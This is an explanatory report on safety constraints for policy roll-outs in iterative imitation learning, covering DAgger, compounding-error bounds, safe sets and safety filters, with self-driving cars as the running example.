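# Safety constraints on policy roll-outs during imitation learning

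## What is a roll-out in imitation learning, and what can go wrong during one?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying an *expert*, a person or control program that already performs it well. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the usual reasons for choosing it: demonstrations are available, a numerical reward for the task is hard to write down, or learning by trial and error would be unsafe. Iterative forms of the method reintroduce some trial and error. Engineers run the partly trained system in its environment, collect the expert's corrections for the situations it gets into, and train it again. Each run is a *roll-out*. A safety constraint on roll-outs is a condition that every run has to meet, however poor the system's own choices still are, such as a car staying on the road.

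### A car that learns to keep its lane

Suppose a self-driving car has to keep its lane, with a forward-facing camera as its main sensor. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the car's position in the lane, its heading and speed, the grip of the road, and the vehicles nearby. The car's computer receives only part of the state as an *observation*, in this case the camera image. An *action* is a command to the steering and to the accelerator or brake. The *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions, usually a neural network. In the standard notation, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy outputs action a in state s.

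*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a policy from the company comma.ai. The policy takes images from a wide and a narrow camera and outputs a desired turning curvature and acceleration. In openpilot, the company's driver-assistance software, the policy steers while a conventional cruise control handles the speed.

Once the policy is running, each action changes the next image. The policy outputs an action a₀ in the starting state s₀, the car moves to a new state s₁, and the process repeats until the run ends. The record of the run is a *trajectory*, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and the number of decision steps is the *horizon*, T. Even a short drive can have a long horizon. In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) ran a fifth-scale car round a dirt track for a minute at 50 decisions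 per second, so T = 3,000.

The expert can be a human driver or a planner. Pan and colleagues used a model predictive controller, a planner that computes the best course over the next two seconds, carries out the first command and then plans again. It relied on satellite positioning and motion sensors that together cost more than $6,000. The policy that copied it, called the *learner* (also the novice or student), used a camera and wheel-speed sensors that cost less than $500. That saving was much of the reason for copying a controller that already worked. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out that the learner's job is to replicate the expert, not generally to outdo it, so a careless expert is itself a safety problem.

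The simplest way to train a learner is *behaviour cloning*. A human drives while a computer stores pairs of image and steering command. An optimiser then adjusts a network until its steering commands for the stored images are as close as possible to the human's, measured for instance by the absolute difference averaged over all pairs. The learner never drives during this procedure, so the data cover only the situations that a competent driver gets into. A driver who keeps to the middle of the lane, for example, leaves few images of a car halfway over the line. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes this gap as the unseen states that arise from the policy's own errors.

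How much this matters seems to depend on the data and the test. *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017) reported that a policy cloned from real driving performed well in simulated surroundings moderately different from any in its data. By contrast, Goff and colleagues' cloned policy passed 5 of 24 simulated tests in which the car starts slightly out of place and has to settle into a sensible position in the lane. Their two policies trained on their own simulated roll-outs passed all 24, even though the cloned policy had the smallest error on recorded human drives.

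### One round of training

Iterative imitation learning fills the gap by running the learner. Projects usually begin with behaviour cloning, because a network with no training at all would mostly visit situations that never come up once it can drive. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, who trained policies on a full-size car, started from 10,000 expert actions. After that, each round has the same steps:

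1. The learner drives, alone or sharing control with the expert, and a computer records the states it visits.
2. The expert supplies the right action for those states.
3. Engineers add the new pairs to the existing data and retrain the learner on all of it.
4. The retrained learner goes into the next round.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced the standard version of this loop, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

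Suppose the car drifts 40 centimetres to the right in a left-hand bend. The expert labels the new image from that spot with the correct action, steering left, and retraining gives the network an example of recovery that the clean demonstrations did not contain. Collecting this example required letting the car drift. Because the most useful data come from runs in which the learner makes mistakes, we cannot make roll-outs safe simply by forbidding mistakes.

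The second step is easier with a planner than with a human, because a planner can compute an action for any state while the learner keeps control. A human who turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car gets no feedback, and Kelly and colleagues argue that this makes the labels worse.

The number of rounds can be small. Kelly and colleagues ran five, most of them with 2,000 new expert actions, and Pan and colleagues ran three, with a single roll-out in each. The loop is still used for much larger networks. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) applies it to camera-based driving models in simulation, with an expert that is a second network and takes a map and the exact positions of other vehicles as input.

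### The safe set

The obvious failure in a roll-out is a collision, which usually becomes unavoidable before it happens. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) illustrates this with a robot moving along a line towards a wall. If the robot's speed is v and its maximum deceleration is b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If the wall is closer than that, the robot will hit it whatever its controller does.

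A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres behind a stationary lorry with no room to swerve, it has not hit anything yet, but even full braking will end in an impact at about 32 km/h. At twice the speed, the car would need 100 metres to stop, four times as far.

The *safe set* is the set of states from which some permitted sequence of actions avoids harm for ever. Derajić's formal condition is that every state in the set has an admissible control that keeps the system in the set at all later times. The safe set is normally smaller than the set of collision-free states, because it excludes collision-free states like that of the car behind the lorry. Roughly the same reasoning applies to sideways motion. If we treat drift towards a crash barrier as motion along a line, a car that drifts at 1 m/s and can accelerate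 sideways at 2 m/s² needs 25 centimetres to stop drifting.

Whether a state is in the safe set depends on the machine and its surroundings, not on the policy. A learner can be well inside the set and steer out of it within a second, and an expert who takes over after that is too late. The set also depends on the assumptions used to derive it. If rain halves the available braking, the stopping distance rises from 25 metres to 50, and a constraint derived for a dry road will allow states that are no longer safe. An engineer can derive the boundary by hand for the robot and the wall, but needs numerical methods for realistic vehicles, which involve more variables and irregular obstacles.

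### Who bears the risk, and when it is highest

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the risk was damage to the car, which weighed 22 kilograms and averaged about 6 metres per second. They thought a single poor decision could lead to weeks of repairs, so they lined the track with soft plastic tubes, and a person with a remote control stopped runs that were about to end in a crash. They left those runs out of the training data.

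A full-size car puts its operators at risk as well. Kelly and colleagues had a safety driver monitor the vehicle at all times, while a second person acted as the expert using an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals. The obstacle cars existed only in software, so hitting one could not hurt anyone. Pedestrians and people in other vehicles, unlike the operators, had not agreed to take part, and the team halted test runs when they entered the area.

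The risk per run tends to be highest in the early rounds. Ross and colleagues warned that the first few policies, trained on little data, may make many more mistakes. They tested DAgger on a video game in which the learner steers a kart along a track floating in space, using screen images to copy a human's joystick movements. With one lap of training per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and did not fall at all after 15. A cloned policy did not improve with more expert laps. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes the same trend in a physical robot trained to fold clothes. Human interventions became rarer as the policy improved, and their frequency served as a sign of whether further rounds were worthwhile.

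At the end of training, DAgger returns the policy that did best on a validation test, but the training roll-outs use every policy in the sequence, including the bad ones. This selection widens the difference in performance between the returned policy and the policies run during training.

Still, more training can raise some risks while lowering others. After Da Col and colleagues fine-tuned one of their driving networks, its distance per infraction nearly doubled, from 0.23 to 0.43 kilometres, but its rate of at-fault collisions rose from 10.2% to 23.4%. Kelly and colleagues saw ordinary DAgger become unstable in later rounds, and suspected that the human expert's labels had got worse as the learner took over more of the driving.

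### Simulated and physical roll-outs

A failed run in simulation wastes only computing time. When the kart fell off its track, the game put it back in the middle. One of the networks that Da Col and colleagues started from left its lane while approaching an intersection and hit an oncoming vehicle, but nobody was hurt because this happened in a simulator. In *DropoutDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) likewise distinguish failures that may be insignificant in simulation from unsafe states that are costly in real experiments.

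Where a good simulator exists, the simplest safety measure is to keep partly trained policies out of physical machines. Goff and colleagues judged such training on real roads costly and impractical, so they ran the training rounds in simulation before the policies went out to users.

This approach depends on how closely the simulator matches the road. One of the team's simulators redraws recorded camera images as if the car stood somewhere else. It typically works only for shifts of less than four metres, and the other drivers in the recording cannot react to a swerve. The flaws in the redrawn images also grow with distance from the recorded path, so the images are least reliable where the learner has strayed furthest, in the states that the rounds are meant to cover. Because the flaws vary with distance, a network can learn to infer the right correction from them instead of from the road.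 To block this shortcut, the team let the image-processing part of the network pass on only about 700 bits of information. Their other simulator, a neural network that generates the next image, reproduced only part of a commanded sideways drift of half a metre.

Other projects run the learner on the machine itself. Pan and colleagues checked their software in a simulator but trained on the real track, where the dirt surface changed between experiments. *DeMaVLA*'s correction rounds took place on the physical robot. Kelly and colleagues combined a real car with simulated obstacles, so the car couldn't hit another car on the course, but it could still hit a person who walked onto it.

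Policies make few physical runs during training compared with the use that follows. Pan and colleagues needed three roll-outs to train their policy, and the expert shared control in each. In about two months, 500 openpilot users made more than 87,000 trips with the two policies from comma.ai, and a driver was expected to take over when necessary. A learner in training is more likely to fail on any given run, but its runs are rare, closely watched, and meant to find its mistakes. What safety constraints must hold while such a learner controls a machine that can hurt someone, and how do they differ from those that must hold once the policy is deployed?

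## Why does a partly trained policy have to be run at all?

Training runs would need no safety constraints if a policy could learn everything from recordings of the expert and take control only once it was good. This works for some tasks. The standard argument that it often fails comes from the paper in which Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger. The argument starts from the fact that a policy's outputs change its later inputs, which doesn't happen in ordinary supervised learning.

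### How a small error rate grows

If a driving policy steers too far to the right, the next camera image comes from further right, where the expert may never have driven, and another mistake becomes more likely. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next. *Covariate shift* is the mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy encounters when it acts, and *compounding error* is the resulting build-up of mistakes.

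*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car whose policy receives its own previous action as an input. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so in recordings of their driving the previous action predicts the current one almost all the time, and the policy learns to rely on it. If the policy then brakes by mistake, that action becomes an input to its next decision and the car keeps braking. Tests on held-out recordings do not reveal the problem, because the previous action in a recording is always the human's.

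Let d_π be the distribution of states that a policy π visits when it acts. We want a policy that makes few mistakes under d_π, but behaviour cloning minimises mistakes under the expert's distribution. Ross and colleagues assume that the dynamics, the rule by which an action turns one state into the next, are unknown and complex, so we can't calculate d_π and can only sample from it by running π. One batch of runs isn't enough, since retraining changes the policy and therefore the states it visits. The argument shows only that the policy has to run somewhere, so a simulator will do if its dynamics are close enough to the real ones.

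Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits. Over a run of T steps, the probability of at least one mistake is at most Tε. After the first mistake, the policy may be in unfamiliar states, where nothing limits its error rate, so it could be wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Covariate shift can therefore increase the expected number of mistakes by at most Tε × T = T²ε.

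With T = 100 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, up to 10% of runs contain a mistake, and each of those runs may contain up to 100 extra mistakes, so the bound is an average of 10 extra mistakes per run. If the policy's inputs did not depend on its outputs, the same error rate would give an average of Tε = 0.1.

The bound is fairly tight. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it. During training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the program's own last prediction. For our numbers, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, roughly half the bound, as one would expect if the first mistake comes on average halfway through the run.

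The bound becomes useless for long runs. Pan and colleagues' one-minute drives had 3,000 steps, for which T²ε is 9,000, three times the number of steps. A cloned policy would need an error rate below one in nine million to guarantee less than one extra mistake on such a drive.

### DAgger, line by line

DAgger collects training data under the learner's own distribution of states. In the notation of Ross and colleagues, π* is the expert and π̂ᵢ is the learner in round i:

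1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the mixed policy πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each step the expert's action goes to the controls with probability βᵢ, and the learner's action otherwise.
3. Run πᵢ for one or more roll-outs of T steps.
4. Record every visited state together with the expert's action for it, whichever of the two was in control.
5. Add these pairs to D.
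6. Train the next learner, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D.
7. After N rounds, return whichever π̂ᵢ does best on a validation test.

The mixing weight β usually starts at 1, which makes the first round identical to behaviour cloning. It can then fall gradually or drop straight to 0, since the theory requires only that its average over all rounds tends to zero. While the expert still acts part of the time, the distribution of visited states can differ from the one the learner would produce alone. Ross and colleagues show that the distance between the two distributions is at most 2Tβ. This distance can never exceed 2, so the bound is informative only when β is below 1/T. For T = 100, β falls below this threshold in round 8 if it is halved every round, but only in round 45 if it is multiplied by 0.9.

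They compared such schedules on the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, using a planner as the expert and scoring each policy by the average distance it covered per stage. A complete stage is about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After 20 rounds, halving β gave a score of 3,030 and dropping it at once gave 2,980, while the policy trained with the 0.9 schedule was still improving. The cloned policy did much worse, often because Mario got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations did not show how to get free. Early DAgger learners also got stuck and filled the dataset with near-identical images, which may be why a little help from the expert improved the result. β is a poor safety device because the expert takes over at random moments rather than dangerous ones. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching also makes the system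 oscillate, which makes it hard for experts to give corrections.

Keeping the old data in step 6 matters for the guarantee because it makes each new learner the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. Online learning theory calls this strategy "no regret" for suitable loss functions, meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. At least one policy in the sequence must then have a loss on the states it visits that is nearly as low as the fixed policy's average.

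The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which is possible with simple linear models but generally not with deep networks. It also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to T, even with unlimited roll-outs in each round. In practice, far fewer rounds have been enough. The kart in the racing game needed only 15, at about 1,000 decisions per lap. *Physical AI* adds that the guarantee depends on how low the loss can be at the visited states, and that it cannot be used to predict how well a policy will perform after a given amount of data.

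### The cost of one mistake

Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and finishes it. If a policy makes mistakes at rate ε in the states that it visits itself, its extra cost over a run of T steps is at most uTε.

We can start with a run that the expert controls throughout and hand its steps to the learner one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover adds at most u mistakes, and only if the learner's action differs from the expert's, which happens with average probability ε. T handovers therefore add at most uTε. Suppose u = 2, because a car that has drifted needs a couple of steps to return to the middle of the lane. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001 as before, the bound is 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2 extra mistakes, compared with 10 for behaviour cloning.

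The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. In the cloning bound, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, while in the DAgger bound it is the error rate on the learner's own states, which include awkward positions the expert never gets into. A network may need more data to reach 0.001 on the learner's states, and may never reach it.

The larger problem is that u can grow with T. Once the learner has let the car get too close to a stationary lorry to stop, an expert who takes over cannot prevent the crash. If every step after a crash has a cost of 1, a mistake near the start of the run adds almost T to the total cost. With u = 100, the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10, the same as for cloning. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger does not improve on cloning in this worst case. Its advantage depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes,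 and safety constraints matter most when recovery is impossible.

The analysis has two further limitations that matter for safety. It caps the cost of each step at 1, so a fatal collision counts the same as a scraped kerb unless the designer scales every other cost down. It also bounds only the cost of the best policy in the sequence, not the cost of the roll-outs that produced it.

However, u counts only actions in states the policy can reach. A constraint that keeps the policy away from states where one action can be fatal should therefore lower u, provided the constraint still applies when the finished policy is used.

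### Cloning whole trajectories

For more than a decade, the contrast between T²ε and uTε was the main theoretical reason for running the learner. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this contrast disappears if the cloned policy is trained to minimise the logarithmic loss rather than the number of wrong actions. The logarithmic loss is the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over all recorded pairs of state and action, and is the usual training objective for language models. Minimising it selects the policy that makes the complete recorded trajectories most probable.

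Recall that T²ε is the product of two factors: the chance that a run contains a mistake, and the cost of such a run. Foster and colleagues bound the first factor directly. After n demonstrations, the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert anywhere in a run is at most a constant times log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies that the learner can choose from. The length of the run does not appear. Nor does it matter whether the expert or the learner is in control, because both follow the same path until they first disagree, and this is how the analysis avoids the penalty for covariate shift. If R is the largest total reward that a run can earn, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

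8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

If the maximum reward per step is 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. Doubling the length of a run doubles the number of demonstrations needed to keep the shortfall the same, whereas under the older analysis it quadrupled the number.

The result has four assumptions:

- The expert's policy is one of the policies that the learner can represent, a condition called *realizability*.
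- The expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, so log|Π| does not grow with T.
- The total reward of a run lies between 0 and R.

Under these assumptions, interaction with the expert does not help in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which a mistake can be repaired with a loss of at most 1. On some version of this problem, every algorithm has a shortfall of at least a constant times T/n, even if the algorithm knows the dynamics and can query the expert during its own roll-outs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) still describes cloning with the logarithmic loss as matching the best possible rate, even when interactive algorithms are included.

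If the third assumption fails and the policy has separate parameters for each step, cloning's quadratic growth returns and DAgger regains its advantage. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² in the worst case, but interactive methods do no better.

Realizability is the assumption that robotics projects are most likely to violate. Foster and colleagues' tests included a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and in both the shortfall did not grow with the horizon. But they gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert, so the assumption held by design. It can fail when the expert has information that the learner lacks, such as the satellite positioning in Pan and colleagues' project. Two positions on the track can look the same to a camera but require different steering, in which case no function of the image can reproduce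 the expert's actions.

If even the best available policy disagrees with the expert in some fraction of the expert's states, ordinary cloning can lose up to that fraction times RT, so the horizon T matters again. Under a stricter measure of the misfit the factor T disappears, so the theory is not settled here. Foster and colleagues themselves expect interaction to help in practice, depending on the problem. In one of their examples, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but any error in it is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger can learn the correction from a handful of episodes without learning the rule, while a method that has only demonstrations and must choose from the same policies has to learn the rule.

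### Continuous actions

A second difficulty is that the analysis counts exact agreement with the expert. This suits a choice between buttons but not a steering angle, which a network will practically never match to the last decimal. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple learning problem in which the average error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of samples, but the probability of an exact match stays at zero.

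Their first result concerns how fast small errors grow when states and actions are continuous and the learner does not know the dynamics. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, with or without the expert's control. A policy is called "simple" here if it is smooth, looks only at the current state, and has the same randomness, if any, in every state. Even so, in some such systems every method that learns a simple policy from demonstrations alone has an error in operation of at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. For T = 100, the growth factor is about 130.

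If the system may be unstable without the expert's control, the factor by which the error grows becomes 2^T. No method that learns only from expert trajectories can avoid this growth on every such system, whether or not the policy it returns is simple. At this rate, an error of 0.001 reaches the ceiling in about ten steps.

The proof uses two versions of the world that produce identical demonstrations. In a one-dimensional illustration, let x be the car's distance from the middle of the lane, and let x change at each step to ξρx + a, where a is the action, ρ is 1.1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The expert starts in the middle and stays there, so every demonstration consists of x = 0 and a = 0, and the learner can't infer the sign of ξ from the data. The correct response to a small drift is a = −ξρx, which removes it in one step. A learner that assumes the wrong sign multiplies the size of the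 drift by 2.2 at every step, so one millimetre becomes 2.7 metres after ten steps. A single label from the expert at any x other than 0 would be enough to determine the sign.

In one dimension the problem can be avoided without such a label, so the full theorem uses systems with more variables. A horizon of 100 steps requires at least 43 variables.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of their stable systems. As training went on, the cloned policy's loss on held-out expert data fell, but the policy performed worse and worse when run. Purely random actions did better than any of the learned policies. The cloned policy in Goff and colleagues' driving tests showed a similar reversal.

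These are worst-case results, and they are weaker under two conditions. An engineer who knows the dynamics can restrict training to policies that keep the system stable, although this may take a lot of computation. Plain cloning also avoids the exponential growth if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough around the usual path. So the theorems show that demonstrations along a narrow path can be insufficient, but not that the learner itself has to produce the missing states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding noise to the expert's actions can prevent the growth without repeated expert feedback, as can committing to several actions at a time in stable systems.

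### Imperfect experts and small networks

Two more situations in which recordings are not enough were identified in theoretical work from 2026. Both fall outside the assumptions of Foster and colleagues.

One case where running a partly trained policy can be necessary is when the expert makes occasional errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a good expert whose action is replaced by a random one with probability η at each step. The learner's goal is to do as well as the expert would without these errors. If it learns only from recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs grows exponentially with the horizon T once η exceeds roughly 1/T, or one action in a hundred for T = 100. If the noisy expert instead labels states from the learner's own roll-outs, the number of roll-outs needed grows only as T².

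Part of the reason is that errors in a recorded demonstration affect everything that comes after them. If the expert errs at each step with probability η = 0.2, the chance that a 100-step demonstration contains no error is about one in five billion. When the learner acts instead, the expert's errors spoil individual labels but do not change what happens next in the run. The main results assume that the learner knows how the noise behaves, though a version for deterministic experts does not need this assumption. The experiments used language models on arithmetic and mathematical reasoning, where a failed roll-out hurts nobody. Human drivers and surgeons surely make errors too, but there is little reason to expect their errors to follow this noise model closely.

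The second situation is a learner with a much smaller network than the expert's. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that cannot represent the expert's policy but can represent its *value function*, the expected total reward from taking a given action in a given state and then following the expert's policy. The quantity u measures differences in the same function, with costs in place of rewards. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert along the learner's trajectories and succeeds under the weaker condition that the learner can represent the value function. They also prove that without interaction, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the number of states, even in a problem with two steps and two candidate value functions.

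In tests on four standard simulated control tasks, the expert's network had 64 neurons in each of its two layers, and the learners' had between 2 and 64. At full size, cloning and DAgger both did well. Both got worse as the network shrank, while OVI performed well even at the smallest size. DAgger also ran its learner, so roll-outs alone do not explain the difference. A variant of OVI needs fewer labels from the expert but about as many roll-outs, which makes it less attractive on a machine that can do damage.

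### When the learner's own states matter

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert and whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach. If the learner can represent the expert, enough demonstrations drive the error rate to zero, and the learner does not need feedback on the states it reaches. They found that the popular benchmarks of the time were problems of this kind and that plain behaviour cloning did very well on them. But their analysis assumes unlimited data. In the examples of Simchowitz and colleagues, the learner can also represent the expert, yet with finite data the errors can grow exponentially. In continuous control, doing without feedback therefore also requires either demonstrations that cover the surroundings of the expert's path or an engineer who knows the dynamics well enough to guarantee stability.

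In the middle case, the learner cannot represent the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state that the learner does, only less often. If the learner visits no state more than ten times as often as the expert does, cloning's extra cost is at most 10uTε. In our example this is 2, between DAgger's 0.2 and the general bound of 10. Spencer and colleagues show that recorded demonstrations and an accurate simulator are enough to remove the factor of ten. The learner still has to run, but only in the simulator, and the expert does not have to label anything new. They speculate that many real problems belong to this case.

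Feedback can also save labels where it isn't strictly necessary. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) keep most of Foster and colleagues' assumptions but count individual labelled states instead of whole trajectories. They prove that interaction is cheaper than cloning if a label on a learner's state costs much less than R/u times as much as a label from a demonstration. With R = 100 and u = 2, that ratio is 50, so the condition is easily met. In simulated control tasks with 1,000 steps, their method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, although the gain was smaller on the easier ones. If mistakes are irreparable, u approaches R, the ratio falls to 1, and the proven saving disappears.

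Feedback is also more valuable when the expert knows more than the learner. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compared interactive and ordinary training with the same budget of 4,000 simulated episodes. Interaction lowered average costs for every expert tested, but mattered most for the expert with full information. Driving projects often use such experts, as Pan and colleagues and Da Col and colleagues did.

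Feedback on states outside the expert's usual path is necessary when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and its mistakes lead to states the expert never visits. It is also necessary when the dynamics are unknown and possibly unstable and the demonstrations follow a narrow path. It is needed in practice, though not in principle, when the expert's errors make long demonstrations without mistakes too rare to collect. In all of these cases, the value of the feedback depends on whether the expert still has a good action to recommend. A label for a state outside the safe set can at best teach the policy to soften the impact. To learn to avoid the crash, the policy needs labels from states where the expert could still prevent it, and some of these are close to the boundary of the safe set.

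## How does a safety constraint on roll-outs differ from one on the deployed policy?

A deployment constraint applies only to the policy that engineers release after the last round of training. A roll-out constraint applies to every policy that runs before then, including the error-prone learner of the first round. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, distinguishes "safe deployment", which permits violations during training, from "safe exploration", which does not. DAgger on its own provides neither, and *ASkDAgger* (2025) names the execution of a policy that is still learning as one of DAgger's safety problems.

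Most research on this distinction comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward instead of an expert's labels. The definitions apply unchanged to imitation learning, but the experimental results do so only in part.

### The two requirements

Let p(π) be the probability that a roll-out of T steps under policy π contains a violation. If π̂ is the finished policy and δ is the highest acceptable probability, the deployment constraint is

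p(π̂) ≤ δ.

Training consists of N rounds with m roll-outs each. As before, πᵢ is the policy that controls the system in round i, including any actions that come from the expert or a safety device. The roll-out constraint is

p(πᵢ) ≤ δᵢ for every i = 1, …, N.

Engineers can also cap the risk of training as a whole by requiring that the probability of at least one violation across all Nm roll-outs stays below some limit.

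The roll-out constraint covers more policies than the deployment constraint. It also applies to the learner together with its protection during training, whereas the deployment constraint applies to the learner without that protection, so either constraint can hold when the other fails.

Suppose a learner drives alone for ten rounds of 50 roll-outs, and its violation probability starts at 0.2 and halves each round. We expect 10 violations in round one, 5 in round two, and just under 20 in total. By round ten the probability is 0.2/2⁹, or 1 in 2,560. If the limit for deployment is 1 in 2,000, the finished policy meets it. But training has caused as many violations as about 51,000 runs of the finished policy would.

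Now suppose a safety driver sits in the car and takes over in time whenever the learner is about to crash. If training stops after the first round, all 50 runs will have no violations. The same learner would crash in one run out of five if it were deployed without the driver.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, trained a simulated running robot to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A rule called a gate decided when a backup took over. One gate, which used a simple prediction of the height after the next action, prevented every violation in training, but the resulting policies were consistently unsafe when they ran without the gate or backup. This was probably because the gate rejected every available action in some states, so there was no acceptable action to learn. Policies trained with a gate that planned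 several steps ahead were consistently safe on their own.

The acceptable probability of a violation per run also depends on the number of runs. Training in our example takes 500 runs. Over the 87,000 openpilot trips, a policy with one violation per 2,560 runs would cause about 34 violations if no driver corrected it. The deployment limit may therefore have to be stricter per run than the training limit. It can still be easier to meet, because it applies only after the policy has learned.

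### Why roll-outs cannot certify themselves

Suppose a team accepts a 5% chance of at least one violation across its 500 training runs. Limiting the probability of a violation to 1 in 10,000 per run keeps the total risk within 5%, because the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05. This holds even if the runs are not independent.

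Showing by experiment that a policy meets this limit takes far more than 500 runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with the certification of finished policies, uses the standard Clopper–Pearson bound. It takes as its upper limit the failure probability p at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would be improbable, say 5%. If n independent runs produce no failure, the limit solves

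(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n. For p = 1/10,000, n is about 30,000. At one minute per run, that is 500 hours of driving without a single violation.

Robotics experiments are usually much smaller than this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a comparatively strict protocol of 50 hardware roll-outs per task, policy and test condition. Fifty runs without a failure exclude only failure rates above 5.8%. The paper also points out that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of roll-outs. By the same reasoning, 30,000 laps of one dry track would provide little evidence about driving on a wet one.

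A larger budget would not solve the problem, because testing also means running a learner that nobody has shown to be safe. If its violation probability is 0.2, the test will end in a violation after about five runs on average. Even a policy with a violation probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of failing the test. Retraining then produces a new policy, to which the old results do not strictly apply. Testing the learner in each of ten rounds would take 300,000 runs to authorise 500.

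The assurance of safety during roll-outs has to come from something that works whatever the learner does, such as a model of the machine and its surroundings. A safety filter, a module that replaces dangerous actions with safe ones, can use such a model to check each action before the machine carries it out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a perfect filter, every run stays in the safe set for any sequence of policies that training produces. The result holds however poor the policies are, so it covers the first round of training as well as the last. But it assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every run starts in the safe set, so errors in the model the filter relies on can invalidate the guarantee.

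An expert who takes over can also prevent violations. In the ten-round example, the learner would cause about 20 violations if it drove alone. To keep the chance of any violation below 5%, a safety driver may miss at most 0.05/20 of them, or 1 in 400. Demonstrating that miss rate takes about 1,200 successful takeovers in a row. That is still a lot, but a project can stage the hazards in a simulator or with dummy obstacles, provided the driver responds to them as to real ones.

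Physical containment is the third option. The soft tubes along Pan and colleagues' track and Kelly and colleagues' software-only obstacle cars made mistakes less harmful without making them less likely. Containment requires an upper limit on the speed and force of the learner's actions, but no prediction of what those actions will be.

With such protection in place, roll-outs can provide some evidence about the learner. Until the first intervention, a run is the same as one the learner would have had alone. If the gate never misses a dangerous action, the learner's own violation rate can't be higher than the share of runs that contain an intervention. Zhou, Gao and colleagues use this idea in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) to decide when to stop training. Once a model-based safety controller no longer intervenes, their confidence in the policy grows with the number of runs.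 By the same arithmetic as before, 50 runs without an intervention exclude only rates above 5.8%. The count also provides no evidence about dangers the gate cannot detect.

A learner can sometimes learn the safety constraint during its roll-outs. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) shows that the learned constraint need not be accurate everywhere. It only has to exclude a "critical set", a subset of the state-action pairs that would lead to failure. In the paper's example, a model-free agent learned a constraint that kept it safe in nearly all the states from which failure was avoidable. This took only 20 episodes and 196 samples, but the agent entered the failure set four times while learning. Such failures may be acceptable for a toy robot, but not for a car among pedestrians.

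### What the constraint can limit

So far this report has treated a violation as a yes-or-no event with some probability. Researchers also use stricter and looser conditions, some of which are poorly suited to roll-outs.

The strictest safety constraint is a *hard state constraint*, under which the system must never enter a failure state. In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) require the policy to copy the demonstrator as closely as possible while keeping d(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t, where d is a measure of danger that is positive in a collision. They count an action as safe only if the system can still avoid a collision afterwards, even under the worst behaviour that their assumptions allow for other road users. The guarantee no longer applies if another driver does something outside those assumptions.

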